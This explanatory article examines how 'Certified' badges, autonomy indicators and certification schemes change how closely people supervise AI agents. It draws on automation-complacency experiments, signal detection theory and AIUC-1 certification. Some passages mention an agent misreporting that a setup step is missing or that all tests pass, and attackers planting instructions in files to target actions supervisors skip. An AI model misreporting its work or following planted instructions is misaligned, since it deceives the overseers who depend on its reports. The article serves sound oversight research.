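# How displaying an AI agent's trust or certification status changes human vigilance

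## What do trust badges, autonomy indicators and certificates tell a person who supervises an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages. The agent's supervisor is the person responsible for watching, approving or stopping those actions. Supervisors seldom know how an agent works internally. They know it through an interface, which often includes a status display, meaning any sign of the agent's standing, such as a "verified" badge, a safety certificate or a label for how much the agent may do alone. The effect of status displays on vigilance, meaning how closely the supervisor checks the agent, is an open question. They may lead people to check too little or help them check where it matters. Few researchers have put a badge on a working agent and counted the failures people missed, so most of the evidence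 comes from related cases such as factory and cockpit automation, labels on AI advice tools, and trust marks on websites.

Suppose a software developer supervises a coding agent that reads the code, edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine. The agent's panel shows two signs, "Certified" and "Runs without asking". The agent has just changed the login page, and its next step is a command that deletes a folder of old database backups.

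The developer can infer from the word "Certified" that an organisation once found that something met a list of criteria, but not which organisation, when, what it assessed or which criteria it used. Knowing these details would tell the developer, at most, how an earlier configuration of the agent did on roughly similar tests, because the assessor never saw this folder or this command.

"Runs without asking" is more useful about the next action in one respect. It means that the deletion will go ahead without a permission prompt, which is a request for the supervisor to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A developer who wants to stop the command therefore has to be watching. But the sign doesn't show whether the deletion is wise. Somebody switched that mode on, perhaps because the prompts were annoying. A developer who sees both signs could also easily conclude that the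 agent runs without asking *because* it passed an assessment. Some schemes do relax approval for skills that have passed verification, but nothing on this panel shows whether that happened here.

### Kinds of status display

A trust badge is a mark or score indicating that someone considers the agent trustworthy, whether an independent assessor, a marketplace or the vendor itself. An autonomy indicator shows how much the agent may do without asking. A certification is a statement, usually by a third party, that a system met stated criteria when it was assessed. These categories overlap because supervisors tend to see a certification as a badge, often a single word in a panel that leaves out the assessment's scope, date and findings.

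Who issues a label matters to people. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about AI labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. Usability and the credibility of the labelling authority influenced the interviewees' trust most. One said of the label, "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves or leave it to a third party.

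Autonomy indicators have a different weakness, because they usually show only one of the several dimensions of autonomy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies and insures agents, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, in July 2026. *Response to Consultation* defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can choose and perform actions without human approval at the time, taking into account the range, duration, reversibility and possible consequences of those actions. By that definition, an agent that may reformat files without approval has far less autonomy than one that may delete backups without approval, but both could carry the label "Runs without asking".

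Any of these displays may be fixed or may update as the agent works. It may also describe either the agent as a whole or a single action.

| | About the whole agent | About a single action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A "Certified" seal | The same standing warning on every command that deletes files |
| Updated live | A reliability score that changes after each task | A confidence figure beside the command about to run |

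The "Certified" badge on the developer's panel is fixed and applies to the whole agent. The "Runs without asking" indicator is nearly the same. It changes only when someone changes the mode, so it looks identical whether the agent is fixing a typo or deleting the backups.

### What a certificate can attest

Some certificates concern a company's management process. The main example for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. If the coding agent's vendor holds this certificate, the developer has some reason to think the vendor is competent, but an auditor could grant it without observing how the agent behaves, for example when it deletes files.

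Others concern a product that an assessor tested on a given date, so the first question is what counts as the product. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. They note that certification typically applies to entire systems, not isolated components. For a coding agent, the entire system is the language model plus its instructions, tools, permissions and approval points. AIUC likewise says that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls.

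Tests also have a limit that no amount of diligence removes. They cover a finite set of cases, and the agent will meet others. A formal proof escapes this limit, at a price. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, explain how it works for a program that invests a customer's money. Let *x* be any set of answers a customer might give and *f(x)* the portfolio that the program recommends. One property worth proving is:

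∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

The property is that the program recommends a low-risk portfolio whenever the customer is averse to risk. Engineers write both the neural network and the property as logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the property holds for every possible input. If it fails for any input, the solver returns a counterexample.

The guarantee covers only the proved property, so the customer of the proved program can still lose money. In the coding case, engineers might prove that the component that runs commands never touches anything outside the project folder. That would be a much stronger assurance than a test report, but it would not protect backups stored inside the project folder.

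### Schemes in use in 2026

AIUC-1, a standard created by AIUC, is probably the agent certification with the most public documentation. Accredited outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, AIUC runs recurring technical tests, and AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, is one of these auditors, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an examination of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation as an auditor, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by thousands of prompts written to make the agent misbehave. Both firms sell the audit, and AIUC discloses that it also has a commercial interest.

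For a coding agent, the standard requires the vendor to have safeguards against actions beyond the agent's intended scope and privileges, and safeguards that promote secure patterns in the code it generates. Outside experts must test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. But some of the controls a supervisor would care about most are optional. AIUC lists flagging high-risk outputs for human review and mechanisms for intervening in real time as optional, and it treats human approval for sensitive tools as a supplemental control. Two agents could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one of them stops for approval before deleting backups.

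In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit for cloud and AI security, announced that companies holding AIUC-1 could add an "AI Agent Trustmark" to their listing in its public STAR Registry. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so one company's entry may show a buyer both a mark about an agent and a mark about a management system. The announcement is aimed at enterprises choosing a provider, whereas the developer already has the agent and must judge one command.

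Issuers differ in how strongly they describe what certification shows. BSI says its certification helps a company demonstrate that its agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for real deployment. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". AIUC's more limited interpretation is the better one to use. These pages are good evidence of what the mark covers, but not of how supervisors understand it.

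Specialised assessors also exist, such as the AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School, which evaluates AI tools for medical use. The EU AI Act has its own legal mark for high-risk systems, the CE marking. In the United States, outside scrutiny of the largest developers so far rests on voluntary pledges. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing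 their work. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an external safety auditor in January 2027, before that auditor had reported anything. The audit would also cover the company and its models rather than a particular agent with particular permissions on a particular machine.

### How a certificate goes out of date

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Suppose the coding agent passed its latest test on March 1. The panel keeps showing the same word even though the vendor replaces the underlying language model on March 15, the developer connects a tool in April that can push code to the live website, and the work shifts in May from writing tests to moving customer records between databases.

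Each of these changes weakens the inference from the certificate for a different reason. With a new model, the running system may behave differently from the one that was tested. Autischer and colleagues raise this for retraining in general, which can alter a system's behaviour and so calls for continuous re-evaluation. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to run internal tests before deploying changes that need formal review, but the next outside test might not come until the end of May. The new tool is a harder case because the developer added it and the vendor may not know. The model is no worse than it was, but its mistakes can now reach the public. The new task involves no change to the software, but the existing evidence doesn't cover that work.

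AIUC says that material changes to the model or its version, system prompts, tools, permissions, memory, degree of autonomy, scale or purpose of use, or threat environment should prompt reassessment. Because the threat environment is included, a certificate can become outdated even if the agent hasn't changed, for instance when attackers discover a new way to plant instructions in the files it reads. The AI Assurance Lab lists similar triggers, including a new model version, altered prompts or guardrails, and a different intended use. It decides case by case whether changes made to fix a deficiency need a limited or full reassessment. Many changes need no reassessment, and AIUC prefers a targeted one where the vendor can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

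A record could include this information. AIUC suggests one that lists the configuration in scope, the date of testing, the open findings and a current status, such as "restricted", "suspended" or "due for reassessment". A supervisor who saw "due for reassessment" on March 15 would have known that the agent needed to be reassessed. They couldn't have learned this from the word "Certified", which looks the same on the day of the test and eleven weeks later.

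### Trust, reliance and vigilance

So far this has all been about the agent. For the supervisor's side everyday speech has one word, trust, and researchers need several.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. According to Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, certainty and control take the place of trust when either uncertainty or vulnerability is missing. For example, a developer who has read an edit line by line and can undo it with one keystroke hardly needs to trust the agent that wrote it.

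Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whatever people believe about it. A badge is a cue to trustworthiness, and Tausch and colleagues stress that a cue works only if the user detects it and uses it. They also explain that a person can use a label as a shortcut and think no further, or the label can prompt closer thought, for example about what the system gave up to earn it. Much of the disagreement over status displays is about which of these happens more often, and theory alone does not settle it.

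Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. But a person's reliance may not match their trust. A developer who thinks highly of an agent may still read every edit because their employer requires someone to check its work, while another who thinks poorly of it may approve forty edits unread because a release is due. Reliance also varies by degree, from reading every line to skimming to reading only the agent's summary.

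Calibration is the match between a person's trust or checking and the system's actual risk. It can worsen even when the person's trust and checking stay the same. If the March 15 update made the coding agent worse at database work, the developer who goes on as before is now less well calibrated than on March 14. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance misuse and link it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite error, in which people reject capabilities that would have helped them, like a developer who rewrites by hand every correct edit the agent makes.

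Researchers measure vigilance by recording how much people look at, verify and catch, or by asking them about it. One measure is the detection rate, the share of an agent's failures that the supervisor catches. Say the coding agent takes 200 actions in a week, four are faulty, and reading an action always reveals its fault. A developer who reads 50 actions at random will catch one of the four on average, a detection rate of 25%. If all four are among the 50 actions that touch the database, and the developer reads those instead, the detection rate is 100% for the same amount of reading. A status display might change how much people read or which actions they read, and a study that records only the amount will miss the second kind of change.

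Complacency means checking less than is justified by the risk and the effort of checking. A developer who stops proofreading the agent's spelling corrections may therefore be acting sensibly, but skimming its database commands because the panel shows "Certified" is complacent. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they do for most people who leave a coding agent running while they answer messages.

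Automation bias is following a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes its starkest form, in which the user defers to the output even when contradictory evidence is available. For example, a developer accepts an agent's report that all tests pass even though the build log on the same screen shows a failure. This differs from complacency, in which the developer would not have looked at the log.

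These distinctions determine what an experiment can show. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing behaviour, and Kohn and colleagues complain that studies often confuse the attitude, the beliefs behind it and the behaviour that follows. If a "Certified" badge raises people's trust ratings of an agent by one point on a seven-point scale, that result doesn't show whether they opened fewer logs.

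## When is it a mistake to check a trusted agent less?

A supervisor can be right to read a certified agent's work less closely than an uncertified agent's, because time is limited and, if the certificate is reliable, that time is better used elsewhere. But supervisors can also check less simply because a badge reassures them. Telling these cases apart requires a standard that can be applied before anything goes wrong. Such a standard comes from arithmetic and theory, so it can define the mistake without showing how often supervisors make it.

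### Counting missed failures

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate, meaning the share of its actions that are faulty, and let *d* be the supervisor's detection rate. Then:

missed failures per action = p(1 − d)

For the coding agent with four faults in 200 actions, *p* is 2%. If the developer catches one of the four, the three uncaught faults make up 1.5% of the agent's actions.

Showing a trust badge can change *d*, because people may look more or less closely once they have seen it, but it can't change *p*. Certification may well have made the agent better, for instance if an auditor found a flaw and the vendor fixed it, but the agent keeps that improvement whether or not the panel displays "Certified". So if showing the badge lowers the detection rate for an agent, more of that agent's failures get through, however good the agent is. Any benefit has to come from the supervisor saving time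 or shifting attention to a riskier agent.

Adding a trust badge to an agent is different from replacing it with a more reliable one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose vehicles for simulated missions with help from an automated adviser that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. People with the more reliable adviser made faster and more accurate decisions because its advice was better, even though its high reliability also made them more likely to accept its rare bad advice. A badge on an unchanged agent could make people equally uncritical without improving the advice they get.

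Now suppose the developer supervises two agents that each take half of the actions. The certified one fails on 1% of its actions and the other on 5%.

| What the developer does | Detection rate, certified agent | Detection rate, other agent | Missed failures as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both equal attention | 50% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Moves attention to the other agent | 30% | 70% | 1.1% |
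| Relaxes on the certified agent and does nothing else | 30% | 50% | 1.6% |

Over 1,000 actions, the certified agent produces five failures and the other agent produces 25. If the developer shifts attention from the certified agent to the other, they miss one more of the five failures but catch five more of the 25, so the total number missed falls from 15 to 11. If they check the certified agent less without checking the other more, the total rises to 16.

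Supervisors may not be able to check everything closely. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. Each request for review uses some of it up and makes the reviewer more likely to approve by rote, so a policy that sends more actions to a human can be less safe than one that sends fewer. This is a good argument for letting supervisors check some agents less closely than others.

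Raising the detection rate on the riskier agent from 50% to 54% would be enough to make up for the extra miss, but the freed attention might not achieve even that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants tested and inspected the work, but their checks didn't turn up the evidence needed to reveal hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their detection of defects varied a lot. A developer could similarly spend the freed half hour rerunning tests that can't reveal the fault, and wrongly believe that this made up for checking the trusted agent less.

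Checking a certified agent less can still be worthwhile for the time it saves. Suppose that reading an action always reveals its fault and that the developer picks actions at random. Reading 30% of the certified agent's 500 actions instead of 50% saves 100 readings and lets one more failure through. If each reading takes a minute, checking less saves time overall when a missed failure takes less than 100 minutes to fix. Reading an action is worthwhile when the failure rate multiplied by the time needed to fix a missed failure is greater than the time needed to read the action. The same certified agent may make a wrong spelling correction, which falls well below that threshold, and wrongly delete a backup, which is probably far above it.

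The severity of failures also matters when people shift attention from one agent to another. They may give a certified agent the more dangerous jobs. If its failures are more than five times as harmful as the other agent's, shifting attention away from it does more harm than good, even though the badge correctly marks the agent that fails less.

The badge may also be wrong. If the certified agent fails on 8% of its actions, missed failures make up 3.25% of all actions with equal attention and 3.55% when attention moves to the other agent. If failures are equally harmful and the two detection rates change by equal amounts, moving attention helps whenever the certified agent fails less often than the other agent, which fails on 5% of its actions. If 1% and 8% seem equally likely to the developer, the certified agent's expected failure rate is 4.5%, and moving attention is still very slightly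 better. Checking the certified agent less without checking the other agent more increases missed failures at either rate.

### Noticing a fault and objecting to it

A supervisor can miss a fault because nothing about the action looked wrong, or because something looked slightly wrong and they let it go. Researchers separate these two cases with signal detection theory, a model of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty actions from good ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault the person needs before objecting.

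Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both people's sensitivity to errors and their tendency to report them. They count unfair outputs as errors, so someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Supervisors of agents have a similar problem. Whether deleting the old backups is an error depends on what the developer wanted, and greater sensitivity doesn't help a supervisor if nobody has decided that.

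In the simplest version of the model, the supervisor sees some amount of evidence that each action is faulty. The amount is higher on average for faulty actions than for sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is usually written *d′*, which is unrelated to the detection rate *d*.

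The best criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard formula as part of a framework for testing how well people work with AI. For a supervisor of agents, it becomes:

β* = [P(good) / P(faulty)] × [(V_approve + C_false) / (V_catch + C_miss)]

Here P(good) and P(faulty) are the shares of the agent's actions that are good and faulty. V_approve is the value of approving a good action, and C_false is the loss from objecting to one. V_catch is the value of catching a faulty action, and C_miss is the loss from missing one. The supervisor should object when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a good one.

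An agent that fails on 5% of its actions succeeds 19 times for every failure, and one that fails on 1% succeeds 99 times. So if the failure rate falls from 5% to 1% and the stakes stay the same, the supervisor should require evidence about five times as strong before objecting.

High stakes pull the other way. Suppose that the value of catching a fault plus the cost of missing one is 50 times the corresponding total for a good action. β* is then 0.38 at a failure rate of 5% and 1.98 at 1%. In the first case the developer should stop an action even when the evidence slightly favours its being fine. In the second, the evidence has to be about twice as likely to come from a faulty action. The simplest model then gives these results:

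| Failure rate the developer expects | Sensitivity | Faulty actions caught | Good actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 93% | 30% |
| 1% | 2 | 74% | 9% |
| 1% | 3 | 90% | 4% |

The first two rows describe the same developer before and after coming to believe, because of the badge, that the agent fails less often. If the agent does fail on only 1% of actions, the new criterion lets about two more faults through per 1,000 actions and avoids roughly 210 needless interruptions. That is a good exchange when a miss counts 50 times as much as an interruption. But if the failure rate is still 5%, about nine more faults get through, and the change is a bad one. In both cases the developer has responded correctly to what they believed, rather than become careless.

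A badge that changes only expectations can therefore move the developer between the first two rows but not into the third. To reach the third, the developer needs better evidence about the action itself, such as a list of the files a command will delete. Researchers use this difference to test the theory. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether language models can recognise AI-written text. The prompt sometimes included the share of AI texts in the study (20%, 50% or 80%), which was supposed to shift the models' bias without affecting their sensitivity. Because the judges were models, the experiment illustrates the method but can't show how human supervisors respond to a badge.

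The theory assumes that the supervisor has looked at the action and must decide what to make of it. But a supervisor who sees a "Certified" badge may only skim the action. That leaves them with less evidence, so the badge can indirectly lower their sensitivity.

Using different criteria for different agents is not in itself a bias. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) finds that a person working with an automated detector does best by using one criterion when the detector raises an alarm and another when it doesn't. A supervisor can treat a badge the same way, if the badge gives real information about the failure rate. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict.

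Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a reviewer tends to miss faults or to stop good actions. Two developers might each review 1,000 actions, 50 of them faulty. If one misses 25 faults and wrongly stops five good actions, while the other misses five faults and wrongly stops 25 good actions, both are right 97% of the time, but they detect 50% and 90% of the faults. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that in AI decision support generally, similar performance can conceal different thresholds for weighing evidence. Counting only the faults people catch is also misleading, because a supervisor could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend placing true but surprising statements among the errors and scoring both. An experiment on badges could do the same with unusual but correct actions.

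### When low monitoring counts as complacency

In the two-agent example, the developer who shifts attention away from the certified agent does better than with either alternative, but still misses 70% of that agent's failures. An investigator who arrived after one of those failures would be wrong to call the developer complacent, though the mistake would be natural, since they would find some damage and a certified agent that the developer had hardly checked.

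Around 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency. They argued that someone with several things to watch can only sample each of them, so even a person who samples at the optimal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. A missed failure therefore doesn't show complacency. To show it, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate and find that the person sampled less often than that. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, they add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

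Other researchers have largely accepted the point about definitions. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe complacency as monitoring below an optimal or normative rate in a way that leads to failures, and they find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from a missed error. This definition is harder to apply in practice. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people how often they would monitor automation in hypothetical scenarios, and interpreted less monitoring as more complacency. There was no optimal rate for each scenario to compare the answers against, so some people who said they would monitor less may have chosen a sensible rate.

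Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation where people had several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and they applied it to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation had constant reliability monitored less efficiently than others, as the complacency account would predict. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring.

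In their model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the view that a more reliable system needs less checking, and with the simple rule of comparing expected losses with the effort of reading. The best strategy always depends on the penalties included in the model, so a researcher who accuses supervisors of complacency should state which penalties the accusation assumes.

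In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue that following a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it plausibly involves negligence. They don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. A developer who ignores a failed build log on the same screen has little excuse. If an employer assigns a developer ten agents and expects a decision every few seconds, the developer may check far too little for the risk, but the mistake is mostly the employer's.

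### Why supervisors seldom know the optimum

The objection to Moray and Inagaki's standard is that it requires knowledge that supervisors may lack. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) lists what is needed to calculate the best criterion: the probability of a fault, the observer's sensitivity to it, and the ratio of costs to benefits. Someone watching dials in a laboratory can learn all three, but the supervisor of a new agent may know none of them.

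Rare failures make an agent's failure rate hard to estimate. An agent that fails on 1% of its actions will get through 300 in a row without a failure about one time in 20, so even a clean record that long doesn't rule out a 1% failure rate. Checking less makes the problem worse, because checking is also how supervisors learn the failure rate. A misleading badge can therefore delay the discovery that it is misleading. If the certified agent really fails on 8% of its actions, a developer with a 50% detection rate needs about 74 actions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. With a 30% detection rate, the developer needs about 124.

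The failure rate can also change within a session. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location after it had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. After the first error, the supervisor could take over, check the agent's later claims more carefully, or let the agent continue. The best choice depends on whether early errors predict later ones.

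The more severe a possible failure, the more evidence a supervisor needs before checking less. If reading an action takes a minute and one failure would destroy a month's work, or about 10,000 minutes, reading is worthwhile unless the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 30,000 actions without a failure, all with the same model, tools and kind of work, and few agents stay unchanged that long. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm an agent's steps, but the only loss it counts is time. For high-stakes actions, it suggests investigating mandatory checkpoints that apply regardless of the system's estimated accuracy, which would avoid relying on an estimate that nobody can make well.

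How closely a person should check an agent also depends on the other safeguards in place. *Systems with Human Monitors* shows that when a person backs up an automated monitor, the best setting for the monitor alone isn't the best for the pair. If an automatic filter stops some commands, a developer needs to know what it stops before deciding how closely to read the rest, and the vendor needs to know how closely developers read in order to tune the filter well.

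The calculations so far treat *p* as a fixed property of the agent, but adversaries can respond to what the supervisor does. An attacker who plants instructions in a file, or who seeks a badge because people relax when they see one, will aim for the actions that supervisors skip. For those actions *p* rises as *d* falls, and a good record from before the attack is weak evidence of what happens next. If a supervisor never reads a certified agent's commands, an attacker can use them without risk of the supervisor noticing. Reading a few at random creates that risk, so it can be worthwhile even if the agent's record alone would hardly justify the effort.

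## What happens to human monitoring when automation rarely fails?

A supervisor who has watched an agent work for weeks without trouble may check it less, even if the panel shows no badge. Researchers have studied this effect since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, control rooms and inspection tasks. Their participants saw no certificates and supervised no AI agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about badges. They do show how vigilance changes without a badge, and an experiment on badges would have to separate the badge's effect from that of a good record.

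### The cockpit experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the software missed.

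*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment, which had 24 adult participants. Four pointers wobbled around the middle of their scales, and 16 times in every ten minutes one shifted off centre. If the software detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault reset itself.

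In one condition the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some people and 9 for others. In the other condition, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

Both groups had caught most malfunctions when they monitored the gauges without automation, and they performed about equally when the automated blocks began. After about 20 minutes, the group whose automation had constant reliability was catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed. The varying-reliability group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up. But when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently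 whether or not its reliability varied.

People in this experiment missed failures mainly because the software's reliability was constant. High reliability made no clear difference. People whose software caught 14 of 16 malfunctions did not differ significantly from people whose software caught nine, though these subgroups were small. Other studies do find that the level of reliability matters. Singh, Tiwari and Singh had 120 non-pilots use a flight simulation and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people working by hand.

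The instructions probably encouraged some of the neglect. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks because the gauges were automated, but also said that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. The instructions can't explain the gap between the groups, since both heard the same thing. The green light, a crude status display, can't explain it either, because it showed "OK" to everyone during every failure.

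Parasuraman and his colleagues explained the gap with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view becomes more fixed if the device seems the same at each later encounter. This is less likely to happen with software whose reliability keeps changing. A "Certified" badge that looks the same every morning might reinforce the view, but the experiment didn't test this.

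The failures were also frequent, at two or seven every ten minutes, whereas a good coding agent might go a whole day without one. Cymek (2024) explains in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who search for rare targets often miss them, which is a concern in breast screening, where only three to five cases in 1,000 are cancers. This low-prevalence effect occurs even without automation. A supervisor of an excellent agent might therefore miss a larger share of its failures than a supervisor of a poor one, even if both distrusted their agents and looked at every action.

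### How attention moves away

The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias through attention. For example, a developer might answer messages while a coding agent runs, because the messages need replies and the agent seems to manage by itself. Checking the agent's log interrupts the replies and usually reveals nothing wrong, so the developer checks less often. As long as the agent doesn't fail, or the developer doesn't notice when it does, skipping checks saves time and does no harm they can see, which makes the next check even less likely. A failure that the developer notices can draw their attention back to the agent.

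How much monitoring declines depends on the person, the situation and the automation. It will probably decline most for a trusting developer who has a release due and a consistent agent. In a study that Merritt and colleagues cite, people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively, though this doesn't settle whether they were wrong to do so.

In this account, competing tasks matter because they draw attention away from the gauges. That fits the finding that people caught failures well when they had only the gauges to watch. It also fits eye-tracking studies in which, according to Merritt and colleagues, people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. But two other research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen and still found complacency. People can apparently have the gauges in front of them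 and still attend to something else, so an interface designer can't fix the problem just by moving the agent's log to a more prominent place.

According to the review, experts become complacent as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. On the attentional account, this may be because an experienced developer's greater skill at judging database commands doesn't help with a command they haven't read. Practice with a reliable agent also consists mostly of watching it succeed, so it rewards paying less attention. Training with planted failures would give people experience of the agent failing.

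The review's conclusions about automation bias are more pessimistic: neither training nor instructions prevent it, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Vendors therefore shouldn't expect much from a line under the badge instructing supervisors to check the output anyway.

### Losing focus with nothing else to do

A supervisor's mind can wander even when they have no other work. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, asked 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. On one day the autopilot chose the wrong side in 7% of encounters, and on another day in 40%. About every two minutes, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about where their attention had just been.

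The volunteers trusted the error-prone autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but there was no significant difference in how often their minds wandered to unrelated matters. Such thoughts rose from about 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Some loss of vigilance may therefore come from monitoring itself. If so, neither making a badge more accurate nor removing it would restore that vigilance. With only 16 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability.

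More recently, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in eye movements. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 12 volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of the autopilot's changes followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from eight to 92 seconds. After longer waits, people responded more slowly. They had also been exploring the display less just before the change, with fewer eye movements and fewer but longer fixations. This effect was small, with an estimated drop of about 10% in rapid eye movements before a change that followed the longest wait, compared with one that followed the shortest.

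Hours of watching affected people's eyes differently than long waits did. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, but made about as many eye movements as before. This suggests that a supervisor can disengage during a quiet spell without being tired, and that a break might not help much if the next hour is just as quiet.

Accuracy stayed at about 90% however long people had waited. But Ficarella and colleagues left out the changes that people didn't respond to, about 10% of the total, and for a supervisor an unanswered change may be the most serious kind of miss. The eye data predicted performance poorly. At best, they distinguished slow responses from fast ones 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An interface that used eye data to decide whether a supervisor was paying attention would often be wrong.

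### The first failure after a run of successes

When an agent finally fails, the kind of failure matters. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. An automated aid gave perfect advice for several trials, then, without warning, gave one group wrong advice and another group none. A control group worked without the aid throughout.

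When the aid was right, people with it diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort. When the aid disappeared, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which they attribute to automation bias.

A coding agent that reports that it can't finish is like the aid that disappeared, because the developer knows that work remains. An agent that wrongly reports that all tests pass is like the aid that gave wrong advice. Agents normally present their work as finished, so many of their failures will be of the second, more harmful kind.

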